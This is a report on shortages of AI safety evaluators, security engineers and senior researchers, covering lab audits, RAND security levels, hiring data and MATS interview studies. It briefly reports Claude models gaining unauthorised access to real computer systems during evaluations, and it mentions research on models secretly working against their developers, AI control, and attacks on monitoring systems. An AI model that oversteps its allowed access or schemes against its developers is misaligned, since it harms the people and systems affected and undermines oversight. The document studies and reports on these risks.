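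Even six may be too few for one lab. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and test results while also trying to design its own evaluations. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He has a commercial interest in thorough security audits, but his point about the volume of material seems hard to dispute.

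Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, sets out the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the models' internal workings to help monitor training. Apollo had about 19 staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount, so the project will occupy nearly a third of its staff unless Apollo has grown a great deal.

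Labs can also turn to larger firms. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. A large consultancy can reassign people far more easily than a non-profit with 35 employees. The shortage may ease quickly if consultants can do this work well, but they may have less experience of the dangers that METR and Apollo study.

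### Audit laws and government evaluators

Legislators have begun to create demand for evaluators that does not depend on the labs' goodwill. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a state registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems. Illinois went further in July by passing an audit requirement that takes effect in 2028. Auditors will check whether companies keep their own safety promises. Irwin (2026) calls this a fairly light requirement in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

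A bill in Massachusetts would demand much more, requiring an annual compliance audit and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, thought a concerted effort could overcome the problem.

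The number of people the Massachusetts bill would require depends on how deep the assessments have to go. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two years of one person's work. Suppose the law covered five companies and required three risk assessments of each every year. Fifteen exercises like METR's would take 45 weeks, about a year's work for one person. Fifteen projects like Apollo's would keep 30 people busy full time. The annual audits would add to the work in either case. METR's exercise was probably too narrow to satisfy the bill, but even the larger figure is only 30 people for the whole state, provided they have the right skills.

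Few of these posts exist yet. The Massachusetts bill was still in conference in November, and a federal proposal for audits, the FRONTIER Act, was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Irwin's sources are therefore mostly predicting a shortage that would follow if lawmakers enacted what safety advocates want. They may well be right, because training takes time and the existing evaluators are already busy. METR's *Updates* list eight assessments of companies' models, risk reports or monitoring systems between March and early November 2026, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI.

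Governments employ their own evaluators, and McAleese estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than METR. But governments also get help from the non-profits. The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under EU law, pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. The UK institute works with METR and helps fund it. So when officials need this expertise, some of the extra work falls on the same few dozen people.

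According to Irwin, most people who work on verification bodies in the United States assume that government would be too slow to do the testing itself and that politics would interfere with hiring and funding. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress who is drafting a bill with Don Beyer, wants the government to do some of the work until enough private auditors exist. That would probably mean expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, while private auditors were also trying to hire. A public employer would struggle to match METR's salaries, let alone a lab's.

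### The standing of evaluation

Low standing among researchers doesn't seem to explain the shortage of people in evaluation, because METR has neither the low pay nor the lack of attention one would then expect. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours lists METR among its "Top-recommended organisations", which is probably the most direct evidence available of its standing among people who want to work in AI safety. Investors study METR's chart of AI progress for signs that the boom is fading, and AI companies have tried to outdo each other's scores on it. Painter gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

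Some of this attention came well before the difficulties Barnes described. TIME reported in 2024 that METR had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, and that Barack Obama had praised it by name. The Indian Express feature appeared about three months before Barnes spoke to Business Insider. If low prestige had been the main obstacle, recruitment should have become easier by then, though skilled people may take more than a few months to change careers.

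The evidence on the other side is weaker. CNBC wrote in October 2026 that evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry only two months earlier, and the Indian Express feature called METR obscure. Both described how well the wider public knew these organisations, and a researcher choosing between an evaluation team and an interpretability team could have a quite different opinion. Interpretability also has far more conference papers, which may matter to someone who wants an academic career, although the counts probably understate evaluation.

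Interpretability companies may also offer larger financial rewards. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A researcher with shares in such a company could become very rich, whereas METR's staff have only their salaries. This could draw people away from evaluation even if they still value the work as much.

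METR's reputation may not extend to routine auditing. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Ambitious researchers might well prefer investigating a rogue AI agent to checking whether a company has followed its own written procedures. This is a guess, but a survey of fellows choosing between the two jobs could test it. On present evidence, low prestige is a poor explanation for METR's vacancies, but it might explain any future shortage of compliance auditors.

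### Access, independence and funding

Some evaluators think that limited time and access to models are bigger problems than a lack of staff. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that labs were giving them much less time before a model's release, sometimes days instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these difficulties on testing being voluntary, which forces evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies. Hiring more people would help with short deadlines, but they would all have to share the same usage limit.

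OpenAI's November agreements led to similar complaints. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that only two of them really seemed free to speak to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

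In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded, with wide uncertainty, that progress was about twice as fast as before. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR could not have written the report without deep access, but readers have to take part of its argument on trust.

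Independence is also hard to maintain when a company chooses its own examiner. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on both of the state's new laws, said evaluators had told her they needed to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. These rules protect its credibility but may make recruitment harder, since a researcher who leaves a lab and still owns shares in it has a financial interest in a company METR is testing.

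Money probably remains a serious constraint for other evaluators. METR's $71 million does not help a smaller organisation that cannot afford the computing for a large test. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was "to a degree" about money, because nobody had worked out who should pay for the work. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, but has said that the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from government.

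The main constraint depends on the company being tested. Doubling Apollo's team would not let it read OpenAI's Slack. At Anthropic, METR already has broad access, so the limit is more likely to be how much six people can read and test. Better access therefore tends to increase the need for staff, and a law that forced every lab to match Anthropic's terms could make the shortage worse for several years.

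Access to labs' internal systems would also make evaluators a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models and later probed its computer systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with such access has more to protect, and needs security specialists whom the labs also want to hire.

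## Security

In their advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, frontier labs ask for information security skills more often than research skills. People worried about AI have been encouraging others to take up security careers since 2019, but few of the world's roughly five million security professionals move into AI safety. The case for a shortage is fairly convincing for experienced engineers who can defend AI systems against foreign governments, but much weaker for security staff in general.

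### What security staff protect, and from whom

A lab's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that hold its abilities. RAND (2024) examined what it would take to stop anyone from stealing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and the developer could not get the copy back.

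RAND's researchers interviewed just over 30 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier labs. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each group. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the security team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
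| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Qualified staff available at all times |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | More people, some with experience of state-backed or similarly persistent attackers |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | More of that experience, the ability to discover unknown software flaws, and the authority to put security first |
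| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | All of this, and probably help from national security agencies |

The two lowest levels are mostly standard good practice, applied thoroughly. At level 3, the lab has to assume that an attacker may be an employee, so it limits access to the weights and sets up two independent layers of defence. Level 4 requires four layers and level 5 requires eight. The threats also extend beyond software to buildings, suppliers and staff, so a complete team needs people who understand hardware, physical security and employee vetting, as well as software engineers.

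The experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought that level 3 defences would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a lab should restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Without agreement on the defences, nobody can say with much confidence how many security staff a lab needs.

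Labs also want to protect their research methods, which are harder to secure than files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an employee can give away some ideas in a brief conversation. They mainly recommend letting each person see only what their work requires. Stopping the most capable states from stealing these methods could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. Much of the burden would fall on researchers, who could no longer talk freely to colleagues.

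80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide for people considering the career, describes two further kinds of work. One is AI control, which treats the lab's own model as a possible attacker. The other is verification, or checking that companies and governments obey rules or treaties on powerful AI. Verification could involve tracking specialised chips or proving what a data centre has been used for, and it draws on cryptography and hardware security. Ten years of defending a company's email system would not necessarily qualify someone for either kind of work.

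### Lab security in 2026

Anthropic had two security staff in 2022, both part-time. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the team had since grown to a few dozen and that Anthropic planned to double it soon. His informed guess was that most labs were between security levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, because the most capable states would eventually make them a priority target, and he guessed that reaching it would take about a third of a lab's budget. RAND concluded in the same year that level 5 was "currently not possible".

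Labs have since invested heavily in security, though most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual monitoring methods were no longer suitable. The security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Staff reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing network traffic by default, and retired old shared services.

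This work overlooked the environments where outside organisations test models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An evaluator's environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence there. It also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which better security can contain without removing.

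Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further measures at the end of November. The company delayed training its next model from November to January and is setting up computing systems that should better protect the weights, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News). Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

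Anthropic is almost certainly better defended than it was in 2024, but an outsider can't tell which of RAND's security levels it has reached. The company has described its improvements without showing how well they would withstand an attack by a determined state. Its competitors' security could be better or worse.

Technology may now be less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models under very strict protection. RAND believes engineers could build it with proven technology. But these data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that serves millions of customers and constantly updates its software could not easily work this way.

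### Security jobs at the labs

The job-board analysis includes 645 advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Information security was among the main skills in 314 of them, or 48.7 per cent. Software engineering appeared in 39.2 per cent and research in 37.1 per cent. Anthropic placed more than a third of the advertisements, but this did not distort the result, since security was among the main skills in 45.5 per cent of its own advertisements.

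Other employers placed 3,009 advertisements on the board, of which 369, or about 12 per cent, were for security. The six labs placed less than a fifth of all the advertisements but nearly half of those for security. At universities, about 20 per cent of advertisements were for security.

These figures probably overstate the labs' need for specialists in AI security. Any large technology company needs staff to protect its laptops, customer records and offices. The analysis also counted posts across Google, not only at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many positions with "AI security" in the description resemble "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools".

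The board's selection of posts also raises the figure. 80,000 Hours considers security at a frontier lab especially valuable, so it has good reason to list security engineers and leave out salespeople. Security must therefore make up less than 48.7 per cent of all the labs' hiring.

Conventional security work still helps protect model weights, because it makes up most of RAND's two lowest security levels, but labs can recruit for it from a large existing profession. Only 52 of the 314 advertisements (17 per cent) also listed research as a main skill, while 129 listed software engineering. Most of these posts seem to need a good security engineer who can learn about AI on the job.

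### Warnings since 2019

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) in 2019. Ladish and Heim followed it up in 2022 with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected states to try to steal advanced AI, and argued that protecting it would take an extraordinary effort because modern AI systems have so many components and suppliers. They also thought AI researchers could learn from security specialists' habit of looking for ways a system could fail, though they warned that this habit is hard to learn and harder to teach.

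The 2023 survey that Zurek cites showed that others in the field shared the concern. Interest in the work was also growing. Ladish said in his talk that about 100 people had come to an event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and that many more were approaching him and 80,000 Hours about the work. He said the field had made a huge amount of progress in two years.

The most specific warning comes from Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, who looked for security problems that matter for advanced AI and have few people working on them. She chose five:

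- protecting models from theft and tampering
- controlling who may use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying how others use their computing power
- getting useful work from AI systems that one does not trust
- preventing or stopping AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to these problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. That is two to three times the 21 full-time equivalents in McAleese's security category, but still very few. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed work that organisations keep private, which could include much of what the labs do.

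She considers some areas of security relatively well supplied with money and staff: protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, making AI-written code secure, red-teaming, and testing models' hacking abilities. She estimates that 150 to 200 people were already working on protecting infrastructure and 120 to 150 on securing AI-written code.

80,000 Hours and Chaver broadly agree about which people the field lacks. 80,000 Hours says that it needs more people "across the board", but most acutely in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Chaver wants mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, the largest cloud-computing companies or national security, and people who have worked closely with the systems that train and run models. Both would particularly value someone who knows security and AI well. Their agreement is some evidence that these shortages are real,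 although the two organisations belong to the same small community and may have spoken to the same employers.

Most of these warnings are about how many people should work on the problem, so they meet the advocate's test for a shortage more clearly than the economist's. None of them includes figures for how long posts stay open. The closest is 80,000 Hours' advice to experienced professionals that employers may hire them faster than they expect. Chaver reports that policy institutes such as RAND could take on more staff, but that technical organisations outside the labs often don't exist. A hardware specialist who wanted to turn one of RAND's proposals into a working product might find no employer to apply to. In that case the field lacks founders as well as engineers, and Chaver invites people to apply for funding to start such organisations.

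### Why few security professionals enter AI safety

If the 120 people Chaver counted all came from the security profession, they would be about one in 40,000 of its members. Even if she missed nine out of ten, the proportion would be only one in 4,000.

These numbers are less puzzling than they seem, because most of the five million have never defended anything against a major intelligence service. Those who have mostly work for governments, defence contractors and the largest technology companies, which all want to keep them. But this does not explain why AI safety attracts so few people without that experience. 80,000 Hours thinks experienced professionals can start applying immediately and learn what they need to know about AI on the job.

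People in AI safety and security professionals often mean different things by "AI security". In AI safety, the term includes protecting people from powerful systems that might act against their developers. A security professional is more likely to think of using AI to detect intruders, or of keeping an employer's chatbot from leaking customer data. One trainer who sells AI security courses to companies finds that students recognise model theft as a problem for their field but seldom think about losing control of AI. Many are also weary of AI after a decade of overhyped products. The trainer says that students are alarmed about the wider risks by the end of the course.

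This testimony comes from someone who sells courses, and it does not show how many students changed jobs. It still seems plausible, and it would explain why AI control and verification lack recruits. It explains the labs' vacancies less well, because protecting a valuable file from thieves is a familiar task to anyone in security.

Pay does not look like a major obstacle outside government. 80,000 Hours reports that even non-profits and small companies can match other security salaries, that labs pay a lot, and that government pays less but offers only a small fraction of the jobs. It gives no figures, and a matching salary may not be enough to persuade someone to leave a secure job for a new organisation with a few staff. Non-profits also have to compete with the shares that labs offer employees. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's market value had settled at about $1.3 trillion soon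 after its flotation.

Security clearances, official permission to handle secret information, may become more important in future. 80,000 Hours says only that being able to get one keeps important options open. Most lab and non-profit jobs presumably don't require clearance, so the requirement can't explain much of the current difficulty in hiring. But RAND's level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that required for the US government's most secret material. If labs adopted similar rules for staff, they would lose many foreign candidates and might wait a long time for the rest to be cleared.

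Secrecy also keeps knowledge from spreading. The trainer had worked in national security, where officials already took attacks on AI seriously. Many practitioners and academics outside that field had never heard of AI security, and the evidence that might have persuaded them the attacks were serious was classified.

A simpler explanation is that security professionals and AI safety researchers rarely meet. Security professionals have their own conferences, blogs and video channels, and few would come across an argument on an AI safety forum. When they do look for work in AI security, they mostly find jobs protecting ordinary companies' AI products. According to 80,000 Hours, most leaders in AI safety have little practical security experience, and some don't realise when their ideas repeat existing security work. Employers without that experience may struggle to write a sensible job advertisement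 or recognise a good candidate.

The jobs themselves may put people off. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers may have few colleagues with security experience, receive little feedback, and build things that nobody uses. A senior engineer at a large company would give up a capable team and a predictable career. More outreach would not change these conditions, though larger security teams might.

The available evidence suggests that, at least outside the labs, the shortage owes more to the separation between the security and AI safety communities, and to their different ideas of the work, than to pay or clearances. Low prestige is a poor explanation today, since 80,000 Hours says that security may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact, and Anthropic put it ahead of research in April. Around 2020, however, few people in AI safety regarded security as part of their field,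 and most AI safety training still prepares people for research. Courses for security professionals now exist, but they will help only if graduates take up the work.

### Moving engineers into security

In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy instead of waiting to hire the people it needed. Some researchers also switched from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August.

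Anthropic's decision to halt most of its product development and borrow its own engineers for security work is strong evidence that it needed the staff, because it was in a fierce commercial race. It is weaker evidence of a shortage, since no employer could recruit 150 specialists in a few weeks, even from a profession with plenty to spare. Anthropic also needed many of these people only for a short time, so borrowing engineers made more sense than hiring.

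The transfer was large compared with the rest of the field. If the 150 engineers spent three months on the work, they contributed nearly 38 person-years. Everyone Chaver could find working on her five neglected problems contributes 40 to 60 person-years annually. The comparison is loose because some of the engineers worked on reliability or privacy, and routine repairs are different from research on an unsolved problem.

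Capable engineers can evidently do much of the security work a lab needs once specialists have told them what to fix. They already know the company's code, and they can learn to remove unnecessary access or replace an old service. The shortage is therefore more likely to be of people who can design the defences, decide what to fix first and judge whether the result would stop a skilled attacker. Retraining might eventually produce such people, but probably not in three months.

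Anthropic still needed more people after the summer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had moved dozens more technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 others, including some senior team leaders. She does not give a separate figure for security. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic lists security first among the areas it must "quickly and dramatically improve", and expects many of its safety goals to need people from several departments. Repeated transfers may mean that the permanent teams are too small, or that the company keeps raising its standards.

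Smaller employers cannot copy this approach. Moving five people to security would have taken a seventh of METR's summer workforce away from other work. A non-profit can buy some protection instead. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, thought small organisations could get most of the practical benefits by using a big provider's standard tools. RAND gives similar advice for level 1. But neither suggested that such tools would keep out a determined state, and attacks by states are a growing concern for an evaluator with access to a lab's internal systems.

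### AI systems with security skills of their own

Some security work now needs less human labour. Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them, and automated systems review changes to the code that runs its infrastructure. Claude is also helping staff replace outside suppliers' software with in-house versions. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered that scale representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

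Every problem that an AI system finds still has to be fixed. If each of the 18,000 problems took an engineer one hour, fixing them all would have taken one person about ten years, or about 80 years at a day each. Claude may have done much of the fixing, in which case the human effort was far smaller, but someone still had to decide which problems were urgent and check that the repairs didn't break anything.

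Anthropic had a similar problem when it used automated monitors to look for flaws in the tasks it trains its models on. People had to judge each task the monitors flagged, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms. At least for a time, automation had made the limited supply of experienced reviewers a bigger constraint.

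More capable models also create more work for defenders. In April Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, saying the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It began working with a few partners to repair them. 80,000 Hours notes that people dispute the precise risks and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. But even if AI doesn't change the balance between attackers and defenders, a model with these skills is worth stealing, and the lab has to protect it from theft and contain it.

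Demand for experienced specialists seems likely to rise over the next few years, while routine checking and repair will probably need fewer people per system. AI can't easily replace staff who vet employees, inspect buildings or negotiate with intelligence agencies. It may eventually be able to design and test defences with little help, but a lab that worries that its models might act against it has a particular reason to keep people who can check the models' security work.

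The outlook for beginners is less clear. A student who starts a conventional security course now may graduate to find that AI has taken over many junior tasks. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to quickly become experts in a narrow area, such as one method of verifying hardware, but warns that work in this field may not stay useful for long.

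## Senior researchers and research managers

Technical AI safety research has more beginners than openings, but employers say they can't find enough experienced people to supervise them. Because the shortage is of experience, it can occur in any subject, from interpretability to evaluation. The fullest evidence comes from two interview studies by MATS, a research fellowship. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the shortage.

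### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) reports on 31 interviews held for MATS in early 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It sorts researchers into three types.

Connectors start new lines of research. They link theory to experiments, and choose experiments based on their own ideas about how AI might become dangerous. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to plan the next, usually within a line of research that someone else started. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that Iterators form and test their own hypotheses, so they are more than engineers carrying out instructions. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute mainly by managing people and projects.

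Different employers wanted different types:

| Employer or funder | Most wanted in early 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

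The labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little use for a second Connector. As they approached 20 staff, they began to need managers. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors with good ideas often start new organisations, and existing employers don't advertise those jobs. Low demand from existing employers therefore doesn't show that the field has enough Connectors.

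Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, said that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, although the study had ranked Iterators first for labs. One of the study's authors replied that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A lab could therefore need a manager most urgently and still hire far more Iterators than managers.

MATS began the study to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the main thing holding AI safety back. It found the claim partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even there, people skills often mattered more than original ideas.

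The lack of senior people was much more prominent in the second study. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but Teichman said labs now wanted ones with exceptional "research taste", meaning good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Interviewees in 2024 had made conflicting predictions.

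Employers' needs may really have changed, but the two studies can't establish this. Different people conducted the interviews, neither study reports how many interviewees held each view, and the second also covered policy work. Teichman called his report a synthesis of impressions and said he had not formally checked how well the first study's findings had held up.

### The supervision bottleneck

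According to Teichman, the few senior researchers soon run out of capacity to supervise others, so employers hire only people who need very little supervision. Employers can't risk a hiring mistake, so they rely heavily on the word of trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Newcomers who still need guidance don't get hired, so they don't get the experience that would make them senior.

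Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 50 able applicants and 10 senior researchers who can each supervise two people. The field can take 20 applicants. It would need 15 more supervisors to take the other 30, and a bigger budget won't help unless it attracts senior people from outside the field.

The number of senior researchers in three years depends on whether employers fill the places they have for newcomers. If the 20 newcomers stay and can supervise others after three years, the field will have 30 senior researchers and room for 60 more newcomers. But if employers hire only people who need no supervision, the 20 never start, and three years later the field still has 10 senior researchers at most. Hiring this way may be sensible for each employer, since it would have to pay to train a newcomer whom a richer lab might then hire.

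Some evidence suggests that supervisors are less scarce than this. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to be mentors in one MATS summer programme, and that MATS had to reject about 80 per cent. He thought that at least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough. MATS accepted about 55 mentors, or roughly one for every two fellows in its usual cohort. At that rate, the good mentors it rejected could have supervised 200 to 300 more people.

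Kidd still considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Both claims can be true if many researchers will guide a fellow for a few months but far fewer can manage an employee for years. A willing mentor may also have no job to offer. Supervision can't be the only limit on fellowships, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many accept fewer people than they have room for. The bottleneck is probably worst after a fellowship, when newcomers need permanent jobs.

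Employers may also learn too little from a fellowship to judge whether someone can work independently. Some of Teichman's interviewees said three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. An employer with no time to supervise new hires therefore has good reason to reject both.

A larger supply of senior safety researchers would not solve every hiring problem in the study. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented it. Frontier labs also need people to build safety measures into their products without making the models worse at other tasks. This takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually gain over years in industry, so the labs mostly move their own engineers into these posts.

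### Research managers

Research managers can enable each senior researcher to supervise more people. They plan, support and coordinate other people's projects without necessarily leading the research. At MATS, they meet fellows regularly and help them stay productive and communicate with their mentors. In the example above, if research managers took over enough of this work for each senior researcher to supervise three people instead of two, the field could take 30 applicants instead of 20.

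Each research manager at MATS supports about six fellows, who estimate on average that this helps them get 18 per cent more done. Together, these gains amount to slightly more than the work of one extra fellow. Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager there, made this calculation and said it was plausible but not obvious that the figures could be taken at face value. Fellows had to guess what they would have achieved without help, and the figure appeared in a post recruiting research managers.

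80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". Few candidates combine management experience and people skills with some knowledge of the research, and people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* finds programme managers, who run fellowships and events, much harder to recruit than researchers because fewer people are interested in the role.

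How scarce research managers are depends partly on what the job requires. 80,000 Hours says that project managers and executive coaches can do it very well without being great researchers. MATS asks for research experience and says that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by a writer who had managed six research groups, recommends three-month research management contracts to researchers who haven't yet found a full-time job. If these researchers can do the work well, the job doesn't always require someone senior.

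The wider labour market has plenty of people with management skills. yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who had little background in AI safety, but that too few were arriving to meet demand. Some employers had made the job easier to fill, which is better evidence of a shortage than complaints about hiring. Google DeepMind separated managing people from leading research, and several growing organisations relaxed their requirements.

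### Other surveys and job advertisements

Surveys by other organisations only partly support MATS's account. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described their hiring needs. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. Senior researchers were not on the list. 80,000 Hours concluded that applicants don't need ten or more years of experience. Several respondents thought a course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background for many jobs outside technical research. Because the survey covered every kind of work, its results could hide a serious shortage of senior researchers.

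BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, which fits Teichman's findings. But BlueDot says a few impressive projects can be enough to show that ability. It also says the managers' organisations are small and can't match the salaries of big technology companies. Some of the experienced people they lack may have better-paid jobs elsewhere.

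All four studies report employers' impressions and give no figures for vacancies or pay. They also overlap, because 80,000 Hours based its article on overlooked roles largely on a conversation with Kidd, who had worked on both MATS studies, though it said other leaders agreed with him. MATS and BlueDot train newcomers, so they benefit if people believe training is needed. That incentive is a weaker reason to doubt MATS's main finding, since a fellowship gains little by announcing that its graduates struggle to find jobs.

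Job advertisements provide a check on people's impressions. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that were open on 17 June, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Only 6 per cent, about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Among the eleven roles that specified a minimum number of years of experience, the median was four.

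These figures fit the claim that employers favour experience, but the senior titles include directors and chiefs of staff as well as researchers. A count on a single day also overrepresents posts that take a long time to fill. If an employer hired equal numbers of junior and senior staff, but took one month to fill a junior post and six to fill a senior one, it would on average have six senior posts open for every junior one. The imbalance could therefore mean that employers want few juniors, or that they find juniors quickly but take months to find senior staff. Either would be bad for beginners, but only the second would suggest a shortage of senior staff.

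### Automation and the demand for researchers

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They thought that people who could choose good questions, direct AI systems and check the results would become more valuable. They had already seen this in programming, where senior engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and produce tangled code that someone has to rewrite. 80,000 Hours also expects delegation to AI to increase the need for experienced managers.

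*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how much alignment research AI could already do. It used teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one of ten known faults in a small model, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent read about earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

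For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, not counting training. Paying one researcher for the full eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

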